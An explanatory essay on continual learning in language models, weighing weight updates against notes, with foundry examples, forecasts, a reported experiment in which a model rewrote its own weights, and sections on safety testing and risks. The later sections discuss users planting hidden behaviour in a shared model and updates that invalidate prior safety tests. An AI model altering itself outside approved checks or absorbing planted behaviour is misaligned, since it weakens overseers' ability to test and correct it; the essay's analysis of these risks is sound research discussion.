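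Small models that keep learning already work well on factory data. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) compares ways of predicting when machines need maintenance, using five years of Bosch records covering 25 product configurations. Models that kept learning as new configurations arrived reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning. These were not language models, and a machine breakdown is a clearer signal than most customer complaints.

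Patel also argues that compressing experience into weights helps a learner generalise. Suppose a foundry has 300 records of wall thickness and scrap rate, and they roughly follow

s = 24% / 4ᵗ⁻³,

where t is the thickness in millimetres, so that every extra half millimetre halves the scrap rate. A search for a 3.7-millimetre wall may find no record, but the formula predicts a scrap rate of about 9%. Compression does help here, but the formula fits in a one-line note. Weights are necessary only for patterns that no readable rule can capture, such as whatever the inspector sees in the X-ray image.

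The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz draws a similar boundary in *why we need continual learning*. It argues that context is enough when the answer, or pieces of it, already exist somewhere, but sees a strong case for updating the weights for genuine discovery, adversarial contests, and knowledge too tacit to put into words. The claim about tacit knowledge holds up better than the one about discovery, which the ARC-AGI-3 results cast doubt on because models with fixed weights worked out rules that nobody had told them.

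Patel also argues that current practice is wasteful. He estimates that 30 to 50% of an AI company's computing serves users without improving the model, even though the model's most informative mistakes appear only in use. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed an internship. This is a good reason for developers to learn from their users, which they can partly do by training the next version on transcripts, but it doesn't show that a model working at one foundry needs new weights.

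### A world larger than any model

Rich Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed reach the same conclusion as Patel for a different reason. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and has to keep updating its approximations.

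Suppose a foundry's results depend on 12 conditions, such as the dampness of the sand, and each has 4 possible settings. There are 4¹², or nearly 17 million, combinations. No training before release could cover them all, but perhaps only a few dozen occur in any one month. A learner that keeps revising its rules to fit the current conditions can work with far less capacity than one that has to store rules for every combination in advance.

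This calculation doesn't determine where the learner has to keep the revised rules. The agent could keep them in a notebook that it rewrites every month, unless they are rules that notes can't hold. The big world hypothesis is thus a strong argument against a system that never learns after release, but it counts against fixed weights only when combined with Patel's argument about tacit skill. Sutton and Javed also consider catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind their own training algorithm. They have a stake in this claim, because they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way.

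In March 2026, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposed a design for such a learner. The Indian Express's *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* describes its three parts. System A learns by observing and predicting, as language models do in pretraining. It scales well but can't distinguish causes from correlations. System B learns by acting and seeing the consequences, which can uncover new solutions but takes a huge number of attempts. System M monitors prediction errors and uncertainty, and controls which data the learner uses and whether it learns next by observing or acting.

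If this design ran the sealed box business, System A would predict the temperature and register the second customer's complaint as unexpected. System M would determine that the old records couldn't explain it, and System B would request a power measurement. The proposal therefore has the machine assess the evidence, which existing update methods mostly leave to people.

But System M itself stays fixed while the agent learns. It manages learning in other parts of the agent, much as a language model with fixed weights can manage its notes. A slower process, modelled on evolution, would improve System M over millions of simulated lifetimes. This would require simulators that have realistic physics and social behaviour and run faster than real time. If Sutton and Javed are right that no simulator comes close to the world's complexity, the process would prepare System M for a simpler world than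 the one it has to work in.

### The case for leaving the weights alone

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, accepts that language models won't learn as people do, but denies that this matters. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he compares the AI industry to aviation, where engineers no longer try to build a bird and instead work on turning the Wright brothers' machine into a Boeing 737. He expects larger models with better access to context to produce something "indistinguishable" from human learning. He thinks continual learning in the full sense will come eventually, but as a new type of AI rather than a refinement of today's models.

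With this comparison, Lambert answers Patel's complaint that people don't learn by storing ever more context, but not the saxophone example, which concerns what a learner can do in the end. "Indistinguishable" is also a demanding standard, and it is hard to check whether models meet it while *Continual Learning Bench* has no human scores.

Patel also judges learning by its result. In 2025, he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. A system with excellent notes could meet that standard without any change to its weights.

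Mowshowitz thinks that better use of existing tools could solve many of Patel's practical problems. For the essays that Patel co-writes with a model, Mowshowitz suggests starting each session with paragraphs that Patel has already rewritten. To stop Claude Code from undoing improvements, he would explain the reasons for them in code comments, where the model would see them before changing anything. He also points out that employers spend years training people, while hardly anyone has put comparable effort into one AI system for one job.

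Patel's podcast offers a small piece of evidence for this view. In 2025 he complained that models were mediocre at choosing clips from his interviews and could not learn his preferences. According to a sponsor's message on the page for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), his team now uses a product called Grok Bot for this work. Grok Bot reads a file of his preferences, suggests edits and sends him its best clips. The message is a paid advertisement, and it makes clear that he still employs editors.

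Greenblatt gives a different reason to doubt that weight updates matter most. In his 2025 reply to Patel, he wrote that for most useful tasks the main limit on AI systems was something other than learning on the job, such as confusion or poor judgement. The bank agents that failed despite having every necessary document are evidence for his view. Learning more about the bank would not help an agent that misapplies the page it has just read, although practice in applying such pages might.

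### Fine-tuning a model for each job

Some people would change the weights before the job rather than during it. A legal software company could fine-tune a general model for legal work and then for one country's law, and a large law firm could fine-tune the result again for each department. Context and notes would then have to supply only what the fine-tuning had not covered. Supporters think few companies do this now because the next general model soon outperforms a specialised one, and that more would do it if general progress slowed.

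Baseten (2026), a company that trains and hosts models for businesses, argues that continual learning is inseparable from specialisation, because remembering becomes harder as the range of what a model has to remember grows. A model used only for casting aluminium can forget French grammar without doing its job worse. Baseten has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument fits the evidence on forgetting, where much of the harm was to abilities outside the new task.

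Narrow specialisation can also waste experience. In Feuerriegel's comparison at Bosch, using a separate model for each product configuration worked less well than the continually updated models, perhaps because separate models couldn't share what the configurations had in common.

Patel objects that people improve without anyone preparing a course for them. His editors noticed many small things and thought about what worked. No one built a training environment for each part of their job, and a small business couldn't afford to build one for a model.

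Running a separate model for each client is expensive too, because a processor works efficiently only when many conversations use the same weights at once. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel puts the best number of simultaneous conversations for DeepSeek V3, a large model, at more than 2,400, and says that an individual with a private copy might pay over a hundred times as much for computing per answer. An engineering office with 30 people running five agents each would have only 150 conversations running at once. Clients who use small adapters instead of complete sets of weights avoid this problem because they can share the main model. Transformer compares an adapter's size to that of a short iPhone video.

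Even companies that sell weight updates don't necessarily expect them to replace notes. Jessy Lin works at Engram, a start-up that wants to train new knowledge deeply into the weights, but in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* she says she expects the various tools to be used together.

### What became of the forecast for 2026

AI lab leaders and researchers have disagreed publicly about how hard continual learning is. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now heads Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that it is a major obstacle. Amodei had said in August 2025 that there was some evidence it was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Amodei's company, went further, predicting that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Behrouz, whose work on Nested Learning had raised hopes, said that Nested Learning might be enough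 but he doubted it.

By late November 2026, public evidence did not support Douglas's forecast. In his August essay, Patel treats continual learning as still to come. In September, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel that failure to solve it was one reason AI might still fall short of expectations in 2036, though he thought this unlikely. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes current continual learning as consisting entirely of text files that software inserts into the context window, sometimes with clumsy results. It presents nightly weight updates as a vision of the future.

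Douglas's more recent account describes a large improvement in how long a model can work unaided. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026), he says that 18 months ago he wrote his code line by line, while a model can now do one or two days' work alone, like a junior colleague. The comparison doesn't address whether the model also gets better over months on the job, as a junior colleague does.

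Researchers are still making progress with weight changes. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, graded practice problems in mathematics and up to 20 chances to test a change. In eight sessions with the main procedure, the model submitted a change in three and withdrew in five. The best change raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, so the improvements did not build on one another. Three smaller models either changed nothing or damaged themselves. The study had not been peer-reviewed, and solving mathematics problems with known answers is very unlike doing a job.

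"Satisfying" is vague enough that Douglas might claim success for a memory product that works well. A laboratory may also have a method it hasn't published. Companies' spending offers a weak clue to what they expect. *What are we scaling?* (Patel, 2025) points out that they were paying for practice environments to teach models to use Excel and web browsers, which would make little sense if those models could soon learn such things at work. But a company might pay for the training now and still hope to make it unnecessary later.

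Other forecasts give later dates. In his 2025 reply to Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028. He reasoned that AI systems would have sped up AI research by then. In the scenario, developers reach this ability gradually by fine-tuning models every week and eventually every day, and a growing share of the data comes from real work.

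### Tests that describe the old weights

Even if weight updates worked well, a company might refuse them, because a model that trains overnight no longer has the weights that were tested.

The computer scientist Yejin Choi raised this problem at Davos in January 2026. The publication Transformer quotes her as saying that machine learning students learn that mixing training with testing is "almost a sin", and that earlier safety tests may not be valid for a model that keeps learning. The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) adds that many methods for making models behave well also assume a single model that doesn't change.

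*In-Cell Learning* offers a partial remedy for models that companies distribute in compressed form, with each weight rounded to one of 16 values. Suppose the neighbouring values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the released file stores one weight as 0.3. Any number between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3. The method lets training move the weight only within that interval, say to 0.33, so rounding the updated weights gives back the released file exactly. The changes are stored in a separate file, so the company can also subtract them.

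Models stored 83 to 99% of a collection of real facts through weight changes within these small intervals. But a model that runs with a weight of 0.33 is not the model that the company tested with 0.3, and *In-Cell Learning* explicitly does not claim that the tests remain valid. The company can restore the exact weights it approved, but its approval applies only to those weights. An ordinary adapter kept in a separate file also leaves the released file intact, but the intervals have the advantage of limiting how far any weight can move. Confining the changes to the intervals reduced the damage to unrelated text prediction in all 16 runs where the comparison was possible.

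The intervals also fill up, and the company then has to round the updated weights into a new release and start again. In the experiments with one of the smaller models, total capacity was only about 2.3 to 3.4 times what the first update used. In one series of six updates with such renewals, an 8-billion-weight model kept at least 94% of what it had learned from each earlier task, but by the end it learned only about half as much from a new task as at the start.

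### Errors, secrets and side effects

A model that learns from its users also learns from those who are wrong or dishonest. Suppose a supplier's sales staff repeatedly tell a shared model that their alloy casts well in 3-millimetre walls. An engineer can trace and delete the claim if it is stored in a note, but not easily if it is in the weights. Patel himself asks on the Dwarkesh Podcast how a developer could stop users from planting hidden behaviour in a model that combines lessons from all of them. He says he knows of little research on keeping a constantly changing model well behaved. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that when several parts of a model learn in parallel, it is hard to tell which one made a mistake.

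Confidential information is a problem even when every lesson is true. If a model trains on one foundry's scrap rates, those figures influence its answers to everyone who uses the same weights. A competitor might ask what scrap rate to expect for thin aluminium walls and receive a figure close to the first foundry's. With external memory, the software can check who is asking before it fetches a note, but it can't restrict lessons stored in the weights this way because every answer uses the weights.

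Training on new material may also change unrelated behaviour. Juggins raises this concern in the title of a 2026 post, *Learning New Facts Can Change LLM Behavior*, listed in Gwern.net's *‘continual learning’ directory*. In the experiments in *In-Cell Learning*, a model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday description, fell by 13.7 percentage points over six successive updates. More than half of that loss came with the first update. Scores on three other general tests fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A company that checked only whether its model had learned the new facts would have missed these losses.

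Lambert objects to who would control such a system. Transformer quotes his warning that fast, personal feedback to a company-owned AI could have effects like those of social media feeds. Given the companies' present incentives, he would rather they didn't offer continual learning to the public.

### Adapters, staged releases and reversal

Supporters of weight updates have answers to most of these objections. Using a separate adapter for each client protects confidentiality, since one client's lessons never enter another client's weights. It also means a dishonest user can affect only one company. But clients then no longer benefit from each other's experience, which was a large part of Patel's case.

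Adapters also tie a company to its supplier, because an adapter works only with the model it was trained for. Patel predicts that switching AI providers will be like firing an employee with months of experience and training a replacement. He expects developers to offer discounts to clients who let models train on their work, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse. A company that keeps its lessons as text is less tied to its supplier, since Tablan and colleagues found that one model could use another's notes.

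In a staged release, the company first tries each tested update on a small part of the work, then extends it if nothing goes wrong. According to The Rio Times, Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every model that has changed itself. That is practical for a monthly update, but a supplier with 200 clients, each with an adapter that changes daily, would need 200 approvals a day, so software would have to do most of the checking.

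Such checks can miss a slow decline. *In-Cell Learning* measured general ability before and after five of the renewals in which updated weights become a new release. Ability fell all five times, by an average of 0.80 points (standard error 0.24), though each drop alone was small enough to be chance. At that rate, a company that accepts any release within one point of the previous one could approve ten releases in a row and lose eight points. It should compare every new release with the original as well as its predecessor.

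On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel suggests that regulators inspect models monthly or quarterly instead of checking them once before release. People already treat human professionals somewhat like this, since nobody re-examines an engineer every time she learns something. But if an engineer learns something false, it affects her own designs, while an update to a shared model reaches all its users on the same day.

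Reversing a bad update limits the damage, but only if somebody notices the problem. Subtracting the update restores the weights but does not repair the pump housings that the foundry cast while it was in use. It also removes any good lessons in the same update. If the company finds a fault in the third of six updates, the last three were trained on top of that fault and may depend on it, so the company may have to withdraw and retrain them too.

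### Observations that would separate the two sides

A fair test would give two copies of one model the same six months of work at the same foundry and the same amount of computing. Both copies would keep notes and build tools, but only one would also train on its experience. Patel would expect the copy that did not train to level off while the other kept improving. Lambert and Mowshowitz would expect little difference, at least with a strong model and well-designed software. The longest sequence in *Continual Learning Bench* is 120 hands of poker, which is probably too short to show where notes stop helping.

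One recent experiment compared how well the two approaches teach a model new facts. According to Inc. Russia, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, including elections, typhoons and economic crises, so that no model could already know what happened. Their method, Synapse, uses one language model to write news articles, questions and examples of good and bad answers, then trains another model on them. Google's open model Gemma 3 answered 79.07% of the questions correctly after this training, compared with 53.73% under an alternative method. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 73.67% and 63.32%.

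Training helped most with questions that required the model to connect several events. It was less reliable for exact figures, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, where searching a database worked better. The researchers favour combining the two. These results fit Patel's claim that compression aids generalisation and the earlier finding that it loses details. But all the lessons were facts already written down, so the experiment doesn't test skills that are hard to put into words, such as playing the saxophone.

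Tasks like the X-ray inspection would be more revealing, because the inspector can't write down what she sees. If an agent with notes and a purpose-built image network matched an agent whose own weights had changed, Mowshowitz's reply would hold for recognition as well as for rules. Patel's view predicts that the agent with notes would lack some of the skill, especially when the job requires combining what the inspector sees with what she knows about the customer.

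Repeating the comparison with each new generation of models would test Lambert's forecast. If he is right, the advantage of changing the weights should shrink as models get better at using context, given the same six months of notes. If the advantage stays the same or grows, scaling alone will not produce human-like learning.

Testing Sutton and Javed's view would require a longer experiment. After training the model on the job for a year, the company could copy it, stop training the copy and give the copy a notebook instead, while the original kept training. If the copy fell behind the original during the second year, the job would require continual weight updates. If it kept up, the company would need to update the weights only during an initial period, like an apprenticeship, and could test and approve the model once, when that period ended.
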